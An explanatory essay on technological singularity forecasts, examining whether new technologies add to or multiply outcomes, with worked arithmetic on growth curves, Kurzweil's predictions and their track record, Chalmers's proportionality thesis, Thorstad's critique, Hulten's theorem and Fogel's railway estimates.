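# Singularity forecasts and whether new technologies add to or multiply outcomes

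## What a singularity forecast claims, and what adding and multiplying mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that past trends are no longer a guide to the future. A singularity forecast is a prediction that this point will come, usually within a few decades. The name comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity where it breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in these forecasts the function is the rate of progress.

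The best-known mechanism comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

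Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the idea famous. In March 1993 he presented his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium. In the abstract, he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version he published under a shorter title, he wrote that the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence would cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth.

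The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the forecast to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which builds on long-run trends in computing. He expects AI to do anything a human can do by 2029. He expects that by 2045, merging with AI will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*).

### Three versions of the idea

These writers' forecasts differ. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and advocate of the singularity idea, sorted them into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim in each.

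The first is accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil. On this view, technological change speeds up further change, so people underestimate the future when they expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong form holds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that a forecaster can use them to predict when a given technology will arrive.

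Vinge's version, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form adds that nobody can predict that future at all, just as a person could not predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as Deep Blue. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by a sceptical computer scientist, similarly defines the singularity as change so rapid that "we have no hope of understanding its implications".

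Good and Yudkowsky's version of the singularity is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

In Yudkowsky's view, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both other schools. The event horizon school holds that no one can describe the world after that AI arrives, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress will then be much faster than the old trend predicts.

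The versions also differ in how much arithmetic they contain. Accelerating change is a claim about the curve of some quantity, so data can support it or count against it. The strong event horizon version holds that life afterwards can't be predicted, so it can't supply figures for that period, but one can still ask what would show that the horizon is getting closer. The intelligence explosion depends on the number of new improvements each improvement leads to. If that ratio is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to ten in total, including itself, and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process continues until something outside it intervenes. The total gain also depends on whether improvements of "similar size" each add ten units or ten per cent.

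### The criticism

A general criticism of singularity forecasts is that forecasters rarely put numbers on what a technology changes, and that they treat each new technology as multiplying what already exists when it may only add to it. This combined criticism has no single author, but versions of both parts have been around for years.

The more familiar complaint is about numbers. *The technological singularity, revisited again* (2010), a post on the blog World of Weird Things, described advocates as "long on talk but short on detail". The problem persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way. He may be right, but nobody can check the statement without knowing which outcome should be rising, and how fast.

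Advocates have partly conceded the point. Yudkowsky wrote a paper about the growth rates to expect when a mind reinvests its intelligence in improving itself, and its closing chapters offer "Three Steps Toward Formality" and describe the subject as an open problem. The hypothesis is sometimes stated in terms of a quantity, however. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers, resulting in a fundamental discontinuity in human history. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" still needs a unit.

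The complaint about multiplying is harder to find stated explicitly. The closest early statement is by the philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, who objected that believers apply the exponential curve of Moore's law to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the cognitive sciences, where nobody has established it. His example was the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from one drop of blood. Taking far more measurements does not greatly improve diagnosis, because doctors already have more physiological data than they can use, and what they lack is progress in pathology and physiology. He also thought that researchers in large cross-disciplinary projects want to believe in "wonderfully synergistic effects" between their own work and everyone else's, and have little reason to check whether those effects exist.

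This is a good account of why people might assume multiplication without evidence, but it doesn't show that the effects add. Nordmann measured no combination of technologies, and his diagnostic example can also count against adding. If better pathology would make the blood data useful, the two are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

In *Singularity review repost*, a review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin (blogging as John Q, 2012) described the same two possibilities. A thousandfold gain in computing could leave the rest of the economy much as it was or spread through it.

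### The two models

Both models need an outcome and a baseline. The outcome is the quantity that the forecast is about, such as output per person, life expectancy or research speed. The baseline is the value that the outcome would have had without the new technology. In the additive model each technology raises the outcome by an amount that does not depend on how high the outcome already is:

outcome = baseline + gain₁ + gain₂ + …

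In the multiplicative model each technology raises the outcome by a factor, so its effect grows with the level already reached:

outcome = baseline × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

If a workshop owner doubles both the speed of the machines and the hours they run, the two changes multiply and output goes up fourfold, because the machines are also faster in the extra hours. If the owner instead opens a second workshop, its output adds to the first one's, and would be the same if the first one made nothing.

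A single observation is consistent with both models. If a technology raises output from 100 to 110, it could have added 10 or multiplied output by 1.1. The predictions differ only when the same technology is applied at another baseline. Starting from 200, the additive model gives 210 and the multiplicative model gives 220. A forecaster who has seen a technology work at one level and wants to predict its effect at a much higher one has to choose, knowingly or not, between the two models.

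For small effects the choice hardly matters. Take two technologies, one worth 2% of the baseline and the other 3%. If the gains add, the outcome rises by 5%. If they multiply, it rises by 5.06%, since 1.02 × 1.03 = 1.0506. In general, with gains *a* and *b* written as fractions of the baseline,

(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*

and the whole disagreement sits in the last term, *ab*. The product of two small fractions is tiny. The product of two large numbers is not. A tenfold improvement is a gain of nine baselines, so two of them give 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 times the baseline if the gains add, and 10 × 10 = 100 times if they multiply. The last term accounts for 81 of that 100.

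The additive and multiplicative models also diverge when there are many small effects. Ten technologies worth 3% each raise the outcome by 30% if their effects add and by 34% if they multiply, which is a small difference. A hundred of them raise it to 4 times the baseline if they add and about 19 times if they multiply. So a forecaster who assumes that effects multiply can reach very large numbers without claiming that any single invention is dramatic.

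### Why the scale matters

Multiplying is the same operation as adding, carried out on logarithms:

log(outcome) = log(baseline) + log(factor₁) + log(factor₂) + …

A technology that multiplies an outcome by ten adds 1 to its base-10 logarithm, whatever the outcome's starting level. Kurzweil's billionfold increase, about thirty doublings, is a gain of 9 on that scale. The same effect can therefore be multiplicative on the original scale and additive on the logarithmic one. Each equal step on a logarithmic chart multiplies the outcome by the same factor.

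Some scales do not support multiplication. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the scale's zero is a convention. An IQ score measures a person's standing relative to a population with an average of 100, so "a billion times the average IQ" is meaningless. Calculations per second can be multiplied by a billion, but a forecast of that increase still needs an argument connecting calculations to "effective intelligence". So we can't tell whether technologies add or multiply until the forecaster names the outcome and the scale.

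### Growth over time

So far we have assumed that the technologies all arrive at once. If they instead arrive one after another at equal intervals, growth is linear when each adds the same amount and exponential, meaning a constant percentage in each period, when each multiplies the outcome by the same factor. A literal singularity requires faster growth than either. It takes something like hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the level, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

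Suppose three economies start at level 1 and initially grow by 1% a year. The first adds 0.01 each year. The second always grows at 1% a year, compounded continuously. The third economy's growth rate is 1% times its level, so it reaches 2% a year when the level has doubled.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.105 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
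| 90 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbolic path takes 50 years to double, then 25 years to double again, then 12.5, so any number of doublings fits within 100 years. The exponential path takes about 69 years for each doubling. After a decade, though, the highest and lowest of the three paths differ by only about one per cent, which errors in economic statistics could easily hide. Even after 50 years, someone who favoured any one of the paths could probably defend it if the data were noisy.

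Nordmann reports a case with even less data. In 2002 people using a brain-machine interface could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The argument was that if progress continued at this rate, the link would match the speed of speech by 2020. Speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 6,000 bits a minute on the same count, and whether the link gets there by 2020 depends on which curve is drawn through the two points. A straight line gives only about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 22 letters. An exponential, multiplying by twenty every four years, passes the speed of speech before 2013 and gives 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020. A hyperbola reaches infinity less than three months after the second measurement. Nordmann himself objected that sending the bits took intense concentration, and that removing that limit would require far more knowledge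 of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

We shouldn't expect a real economy to reach the infinity in the hyperbolic column. When an equation in physics leads to a division by zero, physicists conclude that new laws take over before that point, and the astrophysicist Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, thinks that technological singularities deserve the same treatment. That seems right about the infinity at year 100, but it doesn't rule out the growth by year 90, when the hyperbolic economy is four times the size of the exponential one and growing at 10% a year.

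It is tempting to conclude that a singularity needs technologies that multiply, and that showing they only add would settle the matter. The mathematics does not support this in either direction. Multiplying by a constant factor at regular intervals gives exponential growth and nothing faster, which is the truth in the remark in Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* that positive feedback loops "don't produce singularities; they produce exponentials". (As a general rule it is too strong, since the hyperbolic path is also a positive feedback loop.)

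Adding, on the other hand, can produce a singularity if the steps come faster and faster. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a curve goes vertical at a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. Improvements of a fixed size can then be enough, but if every round takes the same time, the curve never goes vertical, however fast the improvements grow.

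Suppose each round of improvement adds 1 to the level, and the rounds take a year, then six months, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so the level grows without limit in that time. This happens only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time has no limit, and the level grows roughly exponentially. Showing that each improvement adds a fixed amount therefore doesn't show how long the next one will take. For AI systems that work on their own successors, the timing may matter more than the size of the step.

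### Total factor productivity

To test any of this on a whole economy, one needs a measure of technology. Gross domestic product will not do, since it also rises when the population grows, when more women take paid jobs, or when families start paying for child care that they used to do themselves, as *What Limits Technological Progress?* (2014) points out. Economists therefore use total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In the usual notation

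*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *F* is a formula that combines the two inputs, and *A* is TFP. Say that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and that capital earns a third of all income and labour two thirds. The inputs then account for a third of 3% plus two thirds of 1%, about 1.7%, and the remaining 1.3% is growth in TFP. It is a rough measure, because better management and plain errors in the data end up in the same remainder as new inventions.

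The formula makes *A* a multiplier, so doubling it doubles output whatever the amounts of labour and capital. But this describes only how technology as a whole combines with labour and capital at one moment. It leaves open how much a single invention contributes to *A*, whether two inventions together contribute the sum or the product of what each would contribute alone, and how *A* changes from year to year. *Additive Growth*, a working paper by the economist Philippon (2022), addresses the last question. The answers can differ. For example, two inventions might multiply each other's effects in a factory that uses both, while the economy's TFP still rises by the same fixed amount every year.

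## What singularity forecasts measure and what they leave unmeasured

Kurzweil's forecasts are a good test of the complaint about missing numbers because they contain so many. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the instructions per second that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought in 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic chart, where growth at a constant percentage rate would give a straight line. Kurzweil reports that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

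He attributed the curve to two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, which gives exponential growth. As computing gets cheaper, people also invest more in improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. No single technology can sustain this growth, because each follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. When one slows, another takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in his sequence, and he expected computing to keep improving by other means after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

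People can argue about this series because it has units. In *Futurist predictions*, for example, the programmer Dan Luu suspects that the upward bend in one of Kurzweil's charts of chip scaling comes largely from a single data point from before silicon. He adds that chip engineers at the time generally expected the faster-than-exponential period to be short.

### From computing to progress in general

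Kurzweil then extends the law beyond computing. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he presents the same computing series and attributes exponential progress in life, technology and computing to a property of any evolutionary process. In the 2001 essay, he says that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

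Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade reproduces his figures. The first decade then counts as 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives his other claim, that 100 years of progress will take 25 years (20 + 40 + half of 80). Letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800 years for the century, which doesn't change the argument.

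The choice of unit makes a big difference when measuring technological progress. Progress in computing can be measured in instructions per second. For technology as a whole, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) uses dates, noting that stone tools took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread, the printing press about a century, and mobile phones and the web only a few years. These figures mostly measure how quickly people adopt new technologies. A device that everyone owns within five years may still change people's lives less than the printing press did.

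The same short text states the assumption that critics accuse forecasters of making: "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive." His example is the microchip, where each generation has about twice as many components and each component also runs faster, so the two gains multiply. He doesn't show that gains also multiply in medicine or transport, or in the convergence he predicts between genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

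### How he arrives at 2045 and 2029

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. He expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. With the world spending about $10¹² a year on computing, each year's new machines would together perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is his estimate of the capacity of all living human brains combined. He expects $1,000 alone to buy that much by the mid-2040s. He places the singularity at that point, when a year's production of computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

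Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in some 14 years takes about 30 doublings, or one every five or six months, which is about twice the fastest pace in his 2001 essay. AI Impacts raises the more basic objection that he gives no reason for choosing a billion. It asks why the level forecast for the early 2030s, when humanity would already be producing new machines equal to all its brains every year, is not disruptive enough. The group also points out that he compares a year's production of machines with the whole existing stock of brains, though it considers this a minor gap.

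The 2029 date rests on similar hardware figures plus an argument about software. Kurzweil accepts that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". He expects the software to come from studying the brain. As evidence that it will come in time, he says that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year and that databases of brain scans double in size about as often. This argument has the same problem as Nordmann's blood tests. The amount of data is doubling, but Kurzweil has to assume that understanding keeps up with it. He never works out how many years the software will take.

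### The missing relation

All of these steps concern inputs. Forecasting health, wealth or scientific discovery from them requires a measured relation between computing power and the outcome, but Kurzweil mostly assumes the relation instead of measuring it. He asks what scientists could do if they were a million times more intelligent than today's and worked a million times faster, and answers that they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so speed alone accounts for the entire estimate. The gain in intelligence adds nothing to it, and the estimate assumes that research is limited only by how fast scientists think.

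Sandberg's 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes a more careful statement by Kurzweil, from a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil says that the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when the number of users doubles, because its value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. The forecasts need this kind of relation between a technology's growth and its benefits, but this one has an awkward consequence for them. If the number of users grows exponentially, the benefit to each user grows by the same amount each year instead of multiplying.

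Quiggin's review, posted as John Q, tries to fill the gap with economics. His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which people increase their use of computing when its price falls by one per cent. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, they spend more on computing in total, its share of the economy grows, and the whole economy eventually grows at the pace of Moore's law. If they buy less than twice as much, that share shrinks, computing becomes close to a free good, and everything else carries on as before. The familiar growth of around 3% a year continues only if the elasticity is very close to one.

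Quiggin found some evidence for both outcomes. He noted that productivity in communications grew by 4 or 5% a year for decades, and that from around 1990 it grew by 70% a year for whatever people could send digitally. But the book itself took six weeks to reach him from its American publisher, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. He guessed that the elasticity was a little above one. He thought it might stay near one because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponentially more computation.

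The elasticity is very hard to measure. JW Mason gave an example in a comment under the review. Suppose a million computers sell for $1,000 each this year and again next year, but statisticians judge next year's machines to be about 10% better. They record a price fall of about 10% and a rise in quantity of about 10%, so the measured elasticity is one regardless of what buyers wanted. According to Mason, the value of the computers installed in the United States rose by only 3% between 2001 and 2011, while the official index of their quantity rose by 133%. He concluded that there would be no singularity. That was premature, since his figures stop well before the boom in spending on AI hardware, but his point about measurement is still valid.

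Another commenter, John Mashey, showed that even inside the computer, more transistors don't always bring more speed. Moore's law is about transistor counts, but for years chips got faster too, because smaller transistors switch faster. Intel's chips reached about 3 gigahertz in 2002 and were still at about 3 in 2012, when doubling every two years would have taken them to about 96.

### Milestones

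Kurzweil also supports his claim of general acceleration with charts showing that major events in the history of life and technology come closer and closer together. The forecaster Theodore Modis had collected many of these events from various sources. According to Sandberg, Modis found that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present near the midpoint, which implied that change should soon start to slow. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. In reply, Modis criticized Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent and whether technology accelerates at all.

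Milestone data can hardly settle the matter, because someone has to choose the milestones, and recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic. Suppose a historian picks one great event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps shrink tenfold each time and point to an explosion at about the time of writing. A historian using the same method in 1500 would have dated the explosion to about 1500. Sandberg's survey includes an extreme case, a "mindstep equation" that its inventor fitted to five data points and whose dates converge on 2053.

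### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

An intelligence explosion depends on how a designer's intelligence relates to the intelligence of the systems it can design, and it needs no milestones. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that a gain in intelligence always brings an equally large percentage gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. This proportionality thesis is a multiplicative model. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 73rd is a thousand times as intelligent as the starting point.

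The result depends heavily on the word "always". If the first generation improves by 10% and each later gain is nine tenths of the one before (9%, then 8.1%, and so on), the process levels off at about 2.65 times the starting point. The result also depends on how gains are measured. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers said that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the systems designed. Growth is exponential if δ is a percentage, but only linear if δ is a number of points on some scale.

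Chalmers thinks that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. His brief evidence is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects first that Turing is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so the example can't show that the relation holds over many rounds. Second, the example is about design skill, which is different from intelligence. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, but they show only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false.

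More broadly, Thorstad objects that advocates assume enormous growth without evidence to match. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Fast growth also tends to stop. A hyperbola fitted to world population in a famous 1960 paper reached infinity on 13 November 2026, which is next month, but the population stopped following that curve around 1970.

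Thorstad gives further reasons to expect a slowdown, including physical limits, bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014, for instance, even though the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. His argument about performance bears most directly on measurement. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. Transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but he doubts anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

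The evidence from chess and Go is much better than the Turing example, but it is less clear than it looks because ratings in both games are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The right measure depends on the purpose, and for most purposes it is probably the rating, but Thorstad, like Kurzweil, needs to justify the choice of scale.

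### The best reply to Thorstad

The most developed reply is *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also cite evidence on machine learning and model when strong growth would occur.

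In the model's default settings, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A reader objected online that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies don't all have to work on the same answer. Ten copies of Ava, an imaginary star researcher, can work on ten problems, while a laboratory adding ten humans would have to hire people less able than Ava. The reader replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

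I find Kirk-Giannini's reply convincing for the first few copies and the reader's for the millionth.

Economists could measure how fast the returns fall off in between, and they have begun to estimate the returns to software research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the results so far as inconclusive, though the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

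### Equations without measurements

It would be wrong to say that nobody had written the idea down formally. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity" and more than a dozen models, including Robin Hanson's economic models of successive growth eras. Kurzweil's law is among them. In its simplest form it has two equations, where *W* is the world's stock of knowledge, *V* is the pace of technology and *W*′ is the rate at which knowledge grows:

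*V* = *c*₁*W*

*W*′ = *c*₂*V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *W*′ = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then multiplies the right-hand side by the resources available for computing, which he assumes grow exponentially on their own, so the growth rate of *W* also rises exponentially. Sandberg wonders why those resources should grow on their own when knowledge presumably helps to create them. With that link added, *W* reaches infinity at a finite date, a result Kurzweil wanted to avoid.

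In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model of how long a singularity would take once machines come close to human ability. In the model, computing per dollar doubles at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, and more spending adds more artificial ones. At one level of spending, computing per dollar becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of the money this takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes more than twenty-one.

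These equations lack data for the quantities in them. Nobody has a unit for *W* or a measured value for *c*₁. Sandberg warned that growth models produce explosions very easily, and that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. He also found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion in particular could occur.

Yudkowsky (2013) addresses that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by asking each side to write down how much improvement it expects from a given amount of thinking, in a form that past data could refute. He suggests testing these predictions against the evolution of the human brain, the history of Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. One position he lists, that linear gains in performance need exponentially more computing, is the argument Thorstad made eleven years later.

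Yudkowsky's model of good practice is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, enough to double the reaction every two minutes. Fermi had calculated beforehand that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, because he understood how uranium atoms behave. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence that well, and hopes only to learn whether the corresponding number for AI is above or below one.

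### A dispute about history?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think better measurements would not end the argument. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics, and trace the split largely to different readings of technological history. The two sides disagree about how long a period to look at, and about whether to look at single technologies, which level off, or at the whole succession of them, which in Kurzweil's account never does. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle these questions. Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of argument on those who call the transformation inevitable.

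In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams used much the same method as Kurzweil later did, treating a physical quantity that doubles as a measure of progress in general. He noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, turned this into a general law of acceleration, and extended the law to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

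Fisher and Severini are persuasive about claims on that scale, but less persuasive about narrower questions, such as how much an AI system improves with ten times the computing power, or how much more a laboratory discovers with such a system. The answers to these questions do not depend on anyone's philosophy of history.

### How the predictions have turned out

Kurzweil's forecasts can also be judged by his track record rather than his theory. He claims an accuracy of 86%. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found an accuracy of 7%.

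A gap that wide has more to do with how the predictions are graded than with the facts. In *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reader says they would grade track records quite differently from Luu, and notes that another evaluator, Holden Karnofsky, rated Kurzweil somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions difficult to score.

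Volunteers have produced the most useful grades of Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, they judged his predictions for 2009 and found roughly half right and half wrong, with slightly more than 10% impossible to decide. The verdict was "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) split his 1999 predictions into 105 statements. Its organiser strongly suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have done a lot worse. These were not yes-or-no questions, so even 30% correct would be far better than chance, and a hit rate means little without knowing what an ordinary forecaster would have scored.

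Some forecasts clearly missed. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear and glasses would write images directly onto our retinas. In 2001 he said that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that life expectancy since 1950 had risen roughly linearly or more slowly. The criticism that the forecast treated additive growth as multiplicative is fair in this case.

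There are two versions of the forecast for 2029, which still has three years to run. The modest one is that a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Kurzweil has bet that this will happen, and he will probably win given how fluently chatbots now write, though a long examination by expert judges is much harder to pass than a short chat. The ambitious one, as *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes it, is that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That forecast would be wrong if AI failed at even one human task, and many human tasks are physical.

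Even so, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks far less eccentric than it used to. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI within 40 years, by about 2056. AI systems have since become very good at programming and mathematics, and 2029 no longer looks obviously worse than 2056 as a guess. If Kurzweil is right, it will be partly by luck, since today's systems learned mainly from large amounts of text and code and owe little to brain scans.

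### What a forecast has to state

A forecast that others can check needs an outcome, a baseline, the size of the effect, the extent of adoption and a date. Kurzweil's forecasts include some of these.

| Forecast | Outcome | Baseline | Size of effect | Adoption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | Remaining life expectancy | Almost half a year gained per year | More than a year gained per year | Not stated | 2011 |
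| Human-level AI | Tasks an AI can do | Not stated | Everything a human can do | Not stated | 2029 |
| Singularity | "Effective intelligence", no unit | Human intelligence before merging with AI | A billionfold | People merge with AI, number not stated | 2045 |

The forecast about longer lives is the most complete, so it is easy to see that it failed. None of the three forecasts accounts for adoption, which matters because a treatment that adds thirty years to the life of everyone who takes it barely raises average life expectancy if only one person in a thousand can get it.

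A complete forecast for 2045 is easy to write. A forecaster could predict, for example, that by 2045 AI will be doing most of the work in most American firms, and output per person will be ten times what growth of 2% a year from 2025 would have produced. Output per person would have to grow by an average of about 14% a year for twenty years. If it grew that fast from the start, it would nearly double by 2030, so economists could begin checking the forecast fifteen years early.

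## How much one new technology changes the total

Forecasting a tenfold rise in output requires a rule for how much a better technology enlarges the economy. Under the standard rule, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, an improvement in one activity raises total output by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of the economy. Even a large improvement in a small activity therefore adds little to total output, which mostly supports the critics of singularity forecasts.

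### Hulten's theorem

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write the theorem as

d log TFP = Σ *λ*ᵢ × d log *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is the productivity of producer *i*, "d log" means a small proportional change, and *λ*ᵢ is the producer's sales divided by GDP. If electricity companies have sales worth 4% of GDP and become 1% more productive, TFP rises by 0.04%.

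To see why, suppose the companies keep supplying the same amount of electricity. They now need 1% less fuel, labour and equipment, which frees resources worth 1% of their sales. Cheaper electricity will also change what people buy and how they make things, but these small shifts add almost nothing to the gain, because in an efficient economy a dollar's worth of resources was already equally useful everywhere.

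The theorem assumes competitive markets without monopolies or other distortions, and fixed supplies of labour and capital. It is exact only for very small changes. The weights add up to more than 100% of GDP because sales include sales to other firms, so a 1% improvement everywhere raises output by more than 1%. For example, better steel makes machines cheaper, which in turn makes steel cheaper.

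The technology multiplies total output, but by a number very close to one. If the economy doubled in size and every share stayed the same, the same improvement would be worth twice as much, so the additive model doesn't quite fit. It would be a mistake, though, to apply the factor by which one activity improves to the whole economy.

### Making 5% of the economy ten times cheaper

Suppose people spend $5 of every $100 on some activity, and a new technology makes it ten times cheaper. If they buy the same amount of it as before, they now pay 50 cents for it, and what used to cost $100 in total costs $95.50. The same money buys 100 ÷ 95.5 = 1.047 times as much, so total output can rise by about 4.7%. Even if the activity became free, the gain would be only 5.3%.

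If people go on spending $5 on the activity, they get ten times as much of it. Total output then rises by a factor of

10^0.05 = 1.122

or about 12%. When every activity keeps a constant share of spending like this, Hulten's formula is exact for large changes as well as small ones, provided that one works in logarithms. The gain is much smaller than ten times $5 would suggest because each extra unit is worth less to the buyer than the one before.

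The economy has no ceiling in this second case, but it grows slowly. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 12%. A billionfold improvement, the size Kurzweil expects in effective intelligence, is nine tenfold steps and would make the economy 2.8 times as large. Ordinary growth of 2% a year does the same in a little over fifty years.

### What railways added

Railways are the classic historical test because many historians had considered them indispensable to American growth. Fogel published preliminary findings in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) and a book in 1964. He estimated how much more it would have cost to move the same freight by river, canal and wagon if the United States had had no railways in 1890. He called this extra cost the social saving. It included the cost of longer wagon journeys to the water and of the larger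 stocks that merchants would have needed when the canals froze.

He estimated the saving at a little under 3% of national income for agricultural goods and below 5% for all freight. Water transport would have been only moderately more expensive along most of the common routes. He thought his estimates were too high, since people facing higher freight charges would have shipped less.

The estimated effect of a new technology depends heavily on the baseline. Railways would look invaluable compared with no transport at all, but the alternative in 1890 was a large network of waterways that engineers could have extended. Technology forecasts often ignore such alternatives and credit the new technology with everything people do with it.

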